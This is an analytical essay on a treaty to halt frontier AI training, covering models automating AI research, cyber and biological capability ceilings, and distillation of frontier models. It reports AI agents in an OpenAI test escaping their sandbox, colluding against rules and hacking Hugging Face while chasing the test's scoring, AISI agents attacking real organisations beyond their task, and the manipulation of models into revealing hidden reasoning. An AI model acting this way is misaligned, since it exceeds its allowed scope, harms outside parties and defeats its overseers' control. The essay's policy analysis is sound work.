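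### Existing models as researchers

Interviews and employment records can only be used to monitor people. The draft's leniency towards existing models is based on what they could do in August 2025. Even then, its drafters noted that some large technology companies claimed AI was writing a substantial fraction of their code. By 2026, Scher said frontier companies were working to automate their own engineers and researchers, though people were still important to the process. He expects models to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

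A ban that relies on the scarcity of experts would then be much weaker, because anyone with the weights of a capable model could copy it as often as their chips allowed, and the copies would have no colleagues to talk to and no job history. Barnett argues that limits on human researchers would become far less effective, so he counts a model that can automate AI research as dangerous even if it can do no direct harm. Inspectors would have one advantage, since intensive monitoring of software raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

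The main counter-argument is that progress has never depended on ideas alone. In a standard model described by Epoch AI, each doubling of cumulative research multiplies training efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, automated researchers who improve their own software make progress accelerate, and if it is below 1 the acceleration dies out. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's essayist thinks they underestimate past progress, which makes r too low, and ignore the contribution of growing training runs, which makes it too high. He leans towards thinking that a shortage of compute would prevent an explosion, but still gives about a 15% chance of a gain of five orders of magnitude in a year. A gain that large would close either gap in the table above, though his estimate covers AI research in general, most of which uses far more than sixteen chips.

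A hidden group would be short of chip memory, because one of the best open-weight models would fill most of the memory of sixteen H100s and leave little room for experiments. The group could use a smaller, weaker model, or alternate between running the model and running experiments. It could also open an ordinary account with an AI company, use that company's model for the reasoning, and keep its own chips for experiments.

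To block that last option, Scher suggests software that scans prompts and answers for forbidden research, much as companies already scan for help with biological weapons. Users can disguise their requests, and proving to foreign inspectors that the scanning covers every relevant chip would be much harder than installing it. He also considers letting chips run only approved models, but that requires knowing which models cannot do AI research, and no test can yet set an upper limit on what a model can do. For new models, negotiators could limit computer code to 5% of the training data and set a maximum score on tests of research skill. Neither rule would affect models trained before the treaty, including any that people had already downloaded.

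## Are the capabilities that exist before a halt already enough for serious harm?

A ceiling on capability protects people only if they can live with the capabilities it still allows. Suppose the best model on the day a halt begins can already help a small group bring down a hospital's computers or make a biological weapon. The halt would prevent only stronger models. That model would stay in service, and slow copiers would have decades to match it. Premise 4, that the world can live with many copies as capable as the best model at the halt date, would then be false for those harms.

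### The concession in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues accept this reasoning, conceding that controls on training would not be enough once a model could cause catastrophic harm just by running, or could do a substantial part of AI research.

When they judged in August 2025 that existing models could stay in use, they considered only whether running those models would do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. They discuss large cyberattacks and new biological weapons mostly as dangers from future models, and they do not separately assess whether the 2025 models posed those dangers. This fits their priorities, since they expect humanity to survive misuse, but it would do little to reassure a government that joins the treaty because it fears terrorists.

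Barnett makes the broader judgement that no existing model is catastrophically dangerous, so he would let people go on using existing models. He calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it can cause catastrophic harm itself, if it can substantially help to develop a model that does, or if somebody could modify it to do either. He offers no test results to support his judgement about existing models. His sources run to June 2026, so the judgement probably predates GPT-6 Astra.

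The part of Barnett's definition that covers modification matters most for distillation. An open-weight model that is harmless on release could still meet the definition if post-training on a stronger model's answers would make it dangerous. A government deciding which models to leave in use would therefore have to consider each one along with anything people could add to it on a small cluster.

Barnett describes two ways to control the use of a dangerous model. Monitors could look for forbidden work on the chips, such as weapons development, or they could verify that the chips run only approved models. Either way, they would have to cover every cluster that could run the model, and a few chips may be enough to run it. He thinks this may be prohibitively difficult. Scher and colleagues likewise think it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than to check that nobody is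 using an existing one for a forbidden purpose.

### Cyberattacks

The most concrete evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model works alone towards a goal over many steps. A range called The Last Ones takes 32 steps, from first exploration to control of a company's whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

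A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026). With so few attempts, a difference of that size would appear by chance more than a third of the time even between two equally good models. The later version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had done before.

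These networks were easy targets because, as AISI notes, they had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It has stronger protections and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports, but two did.

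| Model | Range | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Industrial control system | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

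The figures for GPT-6 Astra exclude a twelfth run that an unrelated fault cut short (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Twelve successes in twelve attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, still very high. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

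AISI lists many reasons for caution. It had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and it was much smaller than most real ones, with no cloud services or real users. A misconfigured router also let the models reach parts of the network that AISI had meant to block at first. But AISI did not try to get the most out of the models, and it thinks better software around them, a larger budget or a human helper could improve the results.

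Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the older of the two models, reached a more cautious conclusion. It found that offensive use could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. On short tests of single skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% in evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Evasion would matter a great deal against a company whose staff watch the network, but Zero Energy had nobody monitoring its network. The published tests therefore show that models have become much better at breaking in, but give little evidence that they can do so unnoticed.

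In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework, and limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI assigned this rating itself, but a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that restricts its sales.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review Zero Energy's design, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his point that the simulated network may be better protected than many real ones.

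### Attacks on real systems

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model when the agents escaped their isolated environment. The CyberSec Guru's *OpenAI's AI Accidentally Hacked Hugging Face During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that OpenAI confirmed its evaluation was responsible. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to have no contact with each other, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

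The intrusion removes some of the doubt about tests on simulated networks, since Hugging Face was running a real business with real security. It also shows the limits of such an attack, because Hugging Face noticed it and disclosed it several days before OpenAI came forward. The agents had OpenAI's hardware, while a hidden group would have sixteen chips.

Criminals or states may be using AI in the same way. In late November 2026 an AI-assisted attack disabled several online systems of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, and millions of people could not manage their benefits for days. Qubit's *Öt óra kellett az OpenAI modelljének* (2026), relaying Guardian reporting, says the government had not named the attacker. How much the AI contributed is also unknown. An attack like this does serious harm, but a country recovers from it.

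A halt at the end of 2026 would therefore cap cyberattack capabilities at a level where serious harm is already possible. Distilled copies would lack the public models' safeguards, though they might be worse at sustaining long attacks. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months on AISI's short cyber tasks but by about seven on The Last Ones, which involves a long attack. AISI cannot tell whether they fail there because they lack hacking skill or because they lose track of what they are doing. Small distilled models would probably have the same difficulty.

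### Biological weapons

The evidence on biology is mixed. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government release from December 2025, summarises two years of AISI's tests. Models had overtaken researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge, and they were helping untrained people succeed at laboratory work they could not do before.

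*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial, found much less. Researchers gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. Some could consult AI models and the rest could use only the internet. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the whole series, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

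The trial is good evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot did not turn beginners into competent virologists. But only nine participants finished, so it could not rule out a modest benefit, and the AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks. The trial also did not test later models or people with laboratory training. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

Anthropic's assessments cover stronger models and more capable attackers. Its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns help with known kinds of weapon, and its higher one concerns novel kinds. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It treats the lower threshold as reached but judged that the model had not crossed the higher one.

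If Anthropic is right, a halt in the second half of 2026 would cap capabilities above the threshold for help with known weapons but below the one for help with novel weapons. Keeping help with novel weapons out of everyone's hands would be a large benefit, because such weapons could be worse than anything in nature and defenders would have no vaccine ready. Help with known weapons would stay at its existing level. The rating again comes from the company that sells the model, and no outsider has run a trial that could confirm it.

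Developers can try to make open models safer by leaving dangerous material out of the pre-training data. In October 2026, AISI tested this on open-weight protein models and found that the filtering worked and did little damage to other abilities, but might not survive fine-tuning, which small groups can do well below the treaty's reporting threshold. AISI has also tested whether coding agents can rebuild specialised biological tools from a published paper. If they can, withholding such tools from the public achieves less.

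### Loss of control

A ceiling helps most against loss of control, the main danger the MIRI draft addresses, because that risk depends much more on how capable the best model is than on how many people have a copy. If the best models at the time of the halt are too weak to overpower humanity, a thousand models that trail them are probably too weak as well, and nobody has to find them all.

"Probably" is needed because many copies can work together, as the agents did in July. AISI has had a similar incident. While it was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and later examined why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an attack outside its task. It also found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI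 models had.

This behaviour is worrying, but it is also a reason to halt. If stronger models do more of it, stopping at one level gives researchers a fixed set of models to study and correct, whereas a race replaces the models every few months. The corrections would reach declared companies but not hidden ones, so some distilled copies would keep any harmful behaviour they had acquired.

Barnett considers models that can run without people by obtaining their own computing power and copying themselves to new servers. Some might spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm, but he thinks a catastrophically dangerous one could be extraordinarily difficult to shut down once it got out. He cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, that examined measures as extreme as shutting down the global internet, and he doubts that even those would be enough. A ceiling is therefore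 very useful if it sits just below the level at which models become this dangerous, but does little if it sits just above it.

No published result suggests that the models of 2026 could defeat humanity. Their possible use in AI research remains the weaker point in the argument.

### Materials, skill and running copies

People who think the ceiling is tolerable reply that an attacker needs more than a capable model. This argument is strong for biology, where someone has to obtain materials, equipment and a place to work, and carry out procedures by hand that fail for reasons no text explains. Most of the 144 novices who did not finish the series of tasks had instructions available, which illustrates how much of the difficulty lies outside the text. Police and suppliers can also watch for unusual orders, however AI develops.

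That reply is weak for cyberattacks, which take only a computer and a network connection. The limit there would be computing power, since a model has to run for a long time to finish a complex attack. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computation they used brought a similar gain in their progress through an attack, and the gains did not level off.

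Sixteen H100s provide quite a lot of computation by this standard. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens. OpenAI does not publish the size of the model, but if a copy had 200 billion active weights, the run would take

2 × (2 × 10^11) × (7.3 × 10^7) ≈ 3 × 10^19 FLOP

or half an hour at the speed assumed for training, and perhaps five hours at the lower speed of generating text. A hidden group could therefore attempt several long attacks a day, provided that it had a model good enough to carry them through. It could not do what OpenAI's agents did in July. Seven hundred runs of this length would occupy its cluster for about five months.

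The limit on hidden clusters thus works better against mass attacks than against single ones. This is somewhat reassuring for a country worried about simultaneous attacks on its power stations, banks and hospitals, but not for an individual hospital that a criminal targets.

### Time to adapt

Another reply is that society can adapt to a fixed level of danger. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues that controlling who can build or use a capable model gets harder as the cost of building it falls, so societies should also reduce the harm a given capability does. It sorts these measures into avoiding harmful use, defending against it, and remedying its effects. Faster repair of software flaws, for instance, is a defence, and tested backups are a remedy.

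Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. She argues that trying to keep a capability in a few hands permanently will fail, so governments should use the buffer to prepare for its spread.

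The buffer is the lag L in the lag model. During a race it stays a few months long, and a new capability arrives before most organisations have dealt with the last one. AISI warns that the short lag of open-weight models leaves defenders less time. After a halt, once the copies have caught up, defenders face the same AI capabilities every year. The extra time is valuable because many defensive jobs take years, such as replacing old systems that nobody can repair any more.

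A simple calculation shows how much might depend on it. Suppose that 100 groups hold a dangerous copy and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a disaster with it. The chance of at least one disaster in twenty years is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^(100 × 20) ≈ 18%

These numbers are invented, but they allow a comparison of what happens when attackers or defenders improve.

| Over twenty years | 100 groups | 1,000 groups |
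|---|---|---|
| Halt, defences stay as they are | 18% | 86% |
| Halt, defences halve each group's chance every year | 2% | 18% |
| Race, better models double each group's chance every year, defences stay as they are | almost certain | almost certain |
| Race, better models and better defences cancel out | 18% | 86% |

A halt is much better than a race in every matching pair of rows, so a ceiling does offer some protection. But without adaptation, risk still accumulates each year under a halt, and the number of groups matters as much as each group's chance of success. Distillation increases that number, and if nobody defends, tolerating copies raises the risk from 18% to 86%.

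Organisations would also have to adapt during a halt, and their record is mixed. Haigh advised British organisations to repair flaws within hours instead of days, take offline any systems that can't be repaired, and treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. He said none of this advice was new, so many organisations had years to follow it and did not. A halt might even slow adaptation if people conclude that the danger has passed.

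Defenders can use the models too. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI describes using frontier models to look for badly configured settings in its own cloud systems. The British government is trying the models out for defence across the public sector, though *When AI leaves the lab*, its account of the work, cautions that a high benchmark score does not necessarily carry over to real use. Defenders also keep far more computing power than a hidden cluster has. But if each tenfold increase in computing power brings a similar gain, even the 6,250-fold advantage of a data centre with 100,000 H100s amounts to fewer than four such gains. Shared among 1,000 organisations, the advantage shrinks to about sixfold for each, which is less than one gain, and the attacker needs to find only one of them unprepared.

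### Attacks that favour the attacker

Scher and colleagues respond to the case for adaptation by arguing that defence will fail against at least one kind of AI-enabled attack. They add that attackers may have the advantage for a while even where defence eventually wins. For example, people might eventually secure all critical computer systems, but there will probably be a period when AI can attack those systems before they are all secured.

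Their argument about the temporary lead applies to cyberattacks, but a halt would address much of it. In a race, the period of danger may never end, because each new model opens new routes of attack. Under a halt, it ends once organisations have dealt with every vulnerability that models from the halt date can find. Attackers would do a lot of damage in the meantime, and nobody knows whether the period would last two years or fifteen.

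The argument about permanent imbalance is harder to answer, and it is the best reason to reject premise 4 for biology. A vaccine for one pathogen does not protect against the next, and distributing it takes months even when it works. Better air filtration, sewage surveillance for new diseases and screening of synthetic DNA orders would help against many pathogens, and a long halt would leave time to put them in place. Whether they would be enough depends on how dangerous a weapon people could make with help from the models that exist at the halt. On Anthropic's assessment, those models can help with known weapons but not novel ones, and health services have at least some experience with known diseases.

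The argument is weaker as an objection to a halt in particular. Attacks that favour the attacker at the halt-date frontier would do so without a treaty too, and stronger models would probably add more of them. Scher and colleagues use the argument to show that adapting while progress continues will fail. But it does refute the idea that a treaty can ignore copies because defenders will counter them.

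### Why the date matters

All of this depends on when the halt begins, because the ceiling goes wherever the frontier happens to be.

| Start of the halt | Cyber abilities at the ceiling |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | No model had completed one of AISI's ranges |
| May 2026 | One model completed an attack on a weakly defended network in 6 of 10 attempts |
| December 2026 | Two models completed an attack on a hardened network in every finished run |
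| Late 2027 | Open-weight models probably have abilities comparable to GPT-6 Astra's |

The last row is based on Haigh's forecast that open-weight models will probably reach Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. AISI is more cautious, because the lag it has measured does not show that open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. If a halt starts a year later, the longest tasks models can complete by then would be almost six times as long at the 4.7-month rate, or a little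 under three times as long at the eight-month rate. Task length is only one measure, and AISI's longest tasks had become too easy to measure the newest models reliably.

Negotiators could not plan to halt just before capabilities become dangerous because, as Barnett argues, nobody can identify that point in advance. AISI's experience with Zero Energy supports his argument. Its staff built the range and knew the models well, but expected it to last much longer than it did. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring the use of models may become more difficult and expensive the longer the world delays an agreement, and could become impossible.

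The judgement that justified leaving old models alone still looks reasonable for superintelligence, though there is growing doubt about models that do research. It no longer holds for cyberattacks if a government wants to prevent serious harm as well as catastrophe. For biology, it depends on one company's untested assessment.

A treaty that began in late 2026 would have one advantage over one that began a year later. The strongest cyber abilities were then in closed models, behind safeguards and account checks, and the best open-weight models were months behind. Training another open-weight model of that kind would probably break the cap, so small groups would have to close the remaining gap by distillation on limited hardware. Once somebody has published the weights of a model as good as GPT-6 Astra, those groups can download it instead. A government that cares mainly about misuse should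 therefore worry less about when the last large training run happens than about when the last strong open-weight model is released.

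## Can outsiders be denied the outputs of frontier models?

In late 2026 the strongest models run on servers that their owners or partners control, and outsiders can only send them questions over the internet. Companies therefore have some control over who can copy a model, because they decide who may ask, how often, and how much of the model's work they see. A treaty could require companies to limit this access.

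### What a copier needs from a teacher

Someone distilling a frontier model mainly needs its answers to well-chosen questions. CNAS notes that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what and how much to ask. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) adds that the student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its owner obtains and partly on the compute available for training.

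A teacher model can also grade its student's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that accounts it traced to DeepSeek had its model Claude grade answers against a scoring scheme, in place of the program that scores attempts in reinforcement learning. Copiers also have strong models write tens of thousands of new tasks for a student to practise on. Grading by a strong model could also help a hidden group push a student past its teacher, because a strong model may be the only cheap judge of work that no program can check.

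A provider can refuse someone an account, limit how much each account may ask, raise its prices, or show only summaries of the reasoning traces. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, 16 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens would cost $320,000, about fifty times as much as the training run that uses them. Copying one narrow skill costs far less. At the same price and length, the 5,000 answers that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University collected from OpenAI's o1 would cost $100. Prices and volume limits therefore obstruct people who want a broad copy much more than people who want a single ability.

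### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it has high confidence in the attributions because details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and because it traced some requests to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Anthropic's post does not include the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check this evidence. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

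Other American companies and the White House made similar accusations. OpenAI told Congress that month that DeepSeek seemed to be trying to distil American models, according to OKDIARIO. Google had reported a campaign of 100,000 queries against its Gemini models, according to the legal and security site Lawfare. In April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covered a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, took up the companies' complaint.

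The broadest accusation came in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The three American security agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI) have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

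The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and R1 had come out in January 2025. Later versions of DeepSeek's models could have used GPT-5, but not during the period the agencies give. The evidence on training compute also doesn't fully support the claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development, since it shows that several of these companies run large training programmes of their own.

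China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and replied that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to Reuters reporting cited in ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* There is at least one published example of American use. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) repeats a South China Morning Post claim that Thinking Machines, an American company, used several other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its model Inkling. But Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so nobody needs an account under a false name to use it.

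OpenAI then described a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, it began at low volume on 1 July 2026 and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious requests. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* adds that OpenAI linked related activity to more than 15,000 users and had stopped it by 28 July. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators manipulated the models into repeating hidden reasoning in a form the user could see, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering a database.

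OpenAI attributes a core cluster of this activity to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. OpenAI also did not say how many of the requests succeeded. Moonshot had denied in July that Kimi K3 came from distillation. There is better evidence that such extraction was possible. Independent researchers demonstrated it on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, though they could no longer repeat it after the companies responded.

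For a treaty, who does the copying matters less than how ordinary each account can look. The second row of the table below comes from a September 2026 report in which Anthropic says Moonshot sent its own customers' requests to Claude through a network of false accounts.

| Activity | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies' use of Claude, reported in February 2026 | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
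| Moonshot's relay to Claude over ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 |
| Attempts on OpenAI's hidden reasoning over two days | 16,000 | over 4,000 | fewer than 4 |

At the rate in the second row, each account made fewer than six requests a day, but the network could still have collected 800,000 answers in 27 days. DeepSeek used that many worked solutions to train its student models. Anthropic gives the example of a request for careful data analysis, which looks harmless on its own but not when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations.

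### Hiding and spoiling the reasoning

OpenAI has had its best results protecting reasoning traces. It trains its models to recognise and refuse extraction attempts, runs separate classifiers over inputs and outputs, and ties hidden reasoning more tightly to the conversation that produced it. In an internal OpenAI test, automated attackers tried to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer. They succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. When six attacker models tried to recover the reasoning behind the current answer, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

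If those rates held for every request, a copier who wanted 800,000 traces would have needed about 1.5 million requests against the older model. Against the newer one, even the easier attack would take 89 million, which is about sixty times as many and much harder to hide. But average rates don't describe real attackers, who look for one method that works and use it repeatedly. The July campaign used routes that OpenAI had not yet blocked. OpenAI was also testing its own product against automated attackers that it chose.

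Developers also have to protect a model everywhere it is sold. OpenAI said in September that it still had to give versions hosted by partner companies the same protections as its own services. Someone who cannot get the original reasoning can also ask a model to write out plausible steps behind a finished answer. Anthropic says DeepSeek did this. In OpenAI's transfer experiment, a student model trained without the exact reasoning traces still scored around three-quarters or more as high on cyber tests as one trained with them.

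Another approach is to let copiers have the traces but make them less useful for training. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change the probabilities from which a model picks its next token, so that a student model learns much less from the reasoning while the original model still performs well. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, rewrite the traces after the model has produced them. They also aim to add a watermark that the provider can verify later.

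The American agencies likewise recommend that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. But they report that Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such measures, and a copier who notices can discard the altered answers and open new accounts. Watermarks may be more useful to a treaty. Inspectors usually cannot tell whether a training set contains text written by a model, but a watermark that survived in the student model would show them which teacher model the copier had used. Before relying on watermarks, a treaty's technical body would have to determine whether a determined copier could remove them, for instance by having another model paraphrase everything.

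### Keeping copiers out

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The copying it reported happened anyway, through resellers that run large networks of false accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic bans an account, a new one replaces it. The American agencies describe a grey market of such resellers, known as "transfer stations", and say that companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers.

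Anthropic has tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, the types that fraudsters exploited most. OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, a figure that reflects its effort but leaves out the copiers who get through. OpenAI says the weekly number rose markedly over the summer of 2026, which could mean more copying, better detection or both.

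A company can also get round the rules by buying access through a foreign firm that it controls. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how American export law handles a similar problem. Foreign firms on the government's Entity List need a licence, which officials will normally refuse, to receive controlled items, including some that are crucial for developing AI. An Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended this to firms in which a listed company owns 50% or more, but the government suspended it until November 2026. Such a rule works only if the seller knows who the real buyer is, and the resellers exist to conceal that.

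Sharing information helps because copiers spread their requests over several providers, each of which sees only a part. Anthropic and OpenAI pass on technical signs of copying to other companies and to the government. Kratsios's memo promised more sharing and support for joint defences, though Lawfare's writers were "underwhelmed" by its specific commitments. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, reports that a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously passed a bill to punish foreign copiers with export controls and sanctions. Trade-secret law may not help much. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, argued that mass copiers mostly receive output that any customer can get. It added that hidden reasoning chains would make a stronger case but that there was no evidence of anyone obtaining them, a claim that OpenAI's report on the July campaign has since weakened.

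None of these checks works against resold conversations. Some developers buy logs from services that pass their users' questions to a frontier model. The people who asked the questions were real customers with ordinary purposes, so the provider has nothing suspicious to detect. Only a rule for the companies that hold the logs could restrict this trade, and far more companies hold logs than own frontier models.

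### Why higher costs may not be enough

Most of these defences make copying more expensive or the copies worse. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (September 2026) argues that even a material change in cost or quality is unlikely to remove the incentive to copy, and that governments may need broader policy tools. Suppose an ability costs $100 million to develop and $1 million to copy. Defences that made copying ten times as expensive would still leave it at a tenth of the cost of development. The law and security journal Just Security reaches the same conclusion about Chinese laboratories and calls for government action.

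RAND's paper is about protecting America's lead over rival companies, and its argument is weaker for the small groups that a treaty would need to guard against. A criminal group has no $100 million alternative and is limited by its budget. At the invented price above, 800,000 worked solutions of 5,000 tokens would cost $40,000. Raising that to $400,000 would exclude many criminals but would hardly affect a state-backed company. For a narrow skill that costs $100 to copy, a tenfold increase would exclude no one.

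*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), also published by RAND, presents an economic model in which each actor compares the value of an ability with the cost of acquiring it. That cost tends to fall over time once somebody has demonstrated the ability, much as in the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe. As it falls, more and more actors whom the authorities want to exclude seek the ability, and stopping them may eventually take more than the authorities can sustain. A compute cap would slow the fall in cost somewhat, especially if it came with a ban on research. But it would also give resellers new customers, because companies that had planned to train their own frontier models would no longer be allowed to.

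### What changes when the teachers stop improving

During a race, defenders keep having to start again as new models come out. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI had a similar problem when GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September 2026 with safeguards that attackers could defeat more than half the time in the company's own test. Much stronger protections arrived with a new model in November.

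Under a halt, a company could spend years finding the weak points of one unchanging model and improving its defences, where it now has months. The MIRI draft would not stop a company from updating the filters on questions and answers, which are separate, usually small programs. Training the model itself to refuse extraction would count as post-training, but training on a modest set of examples would probably stay below the draft's reporting threshold.

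The halt would also keep leaked answers useful. Answers collected from GPT-4 in 2023 are of little use for training a good model in 2026, because better teacher models have appeared since. If the frontier stopped moving, answers collected in the first week would be as useful as those collected in the twentieth year. A group that got 100 requests a day past a provider would need 22 years to collect 800,000 answers, but twenty such groups sharing their answers would need 13 months. Answers that copiers had already saved when the treaty took effect, which may be billions of tokens if the American agencies are right, would also stay useful.

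A provider can therefore tolerate very few leaks of its models' most dangerous skills, even if it can tolerate some copying of their general ability. This is a reason to put the strictest controls in place when strong models first come into service, well before a halt begins.

### States that own their teachers

Limits on accounts restrain outsiders, but they do almost nothing to stop a member state from cheating if its own companies have frontier models. American or Chinese agencies could ask a company in their own country for its model's full reasoning and its probabilities for every token, which make much better training material than anything a customer sees.

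A member that secretly distils its own best model gets a copy no better than the original, which it may lawfully run anyway, so this does little to undermine a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence. The member would gain more by giving the copy to an ally or a proxy force, since the copy would come without safeguards. A treaty that aims to prevent misuse would therefore need a rule against supplying outsiders, much as arms treaties forbid transfers as well as possession.

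A member could also want access to the other side's models. Denying China access to American models would preserve at most the few months by which the best Chinese open-weight models trail the American frontier. The United States might value that lead highly. China would see the denial as an attempt to keep it behind by treaty, and Beijing has already threatened "countermeasures" if Washington uses accusations of distillation to contain Chinese AI. Because each country would have a veto on the MIRI draft's Executive Council, a dispute over access could block cooperation on matters more important for preventing superintelligence. Negotiators might do better to let members use each other's services on equal terms and direct the access rules at everyone else.

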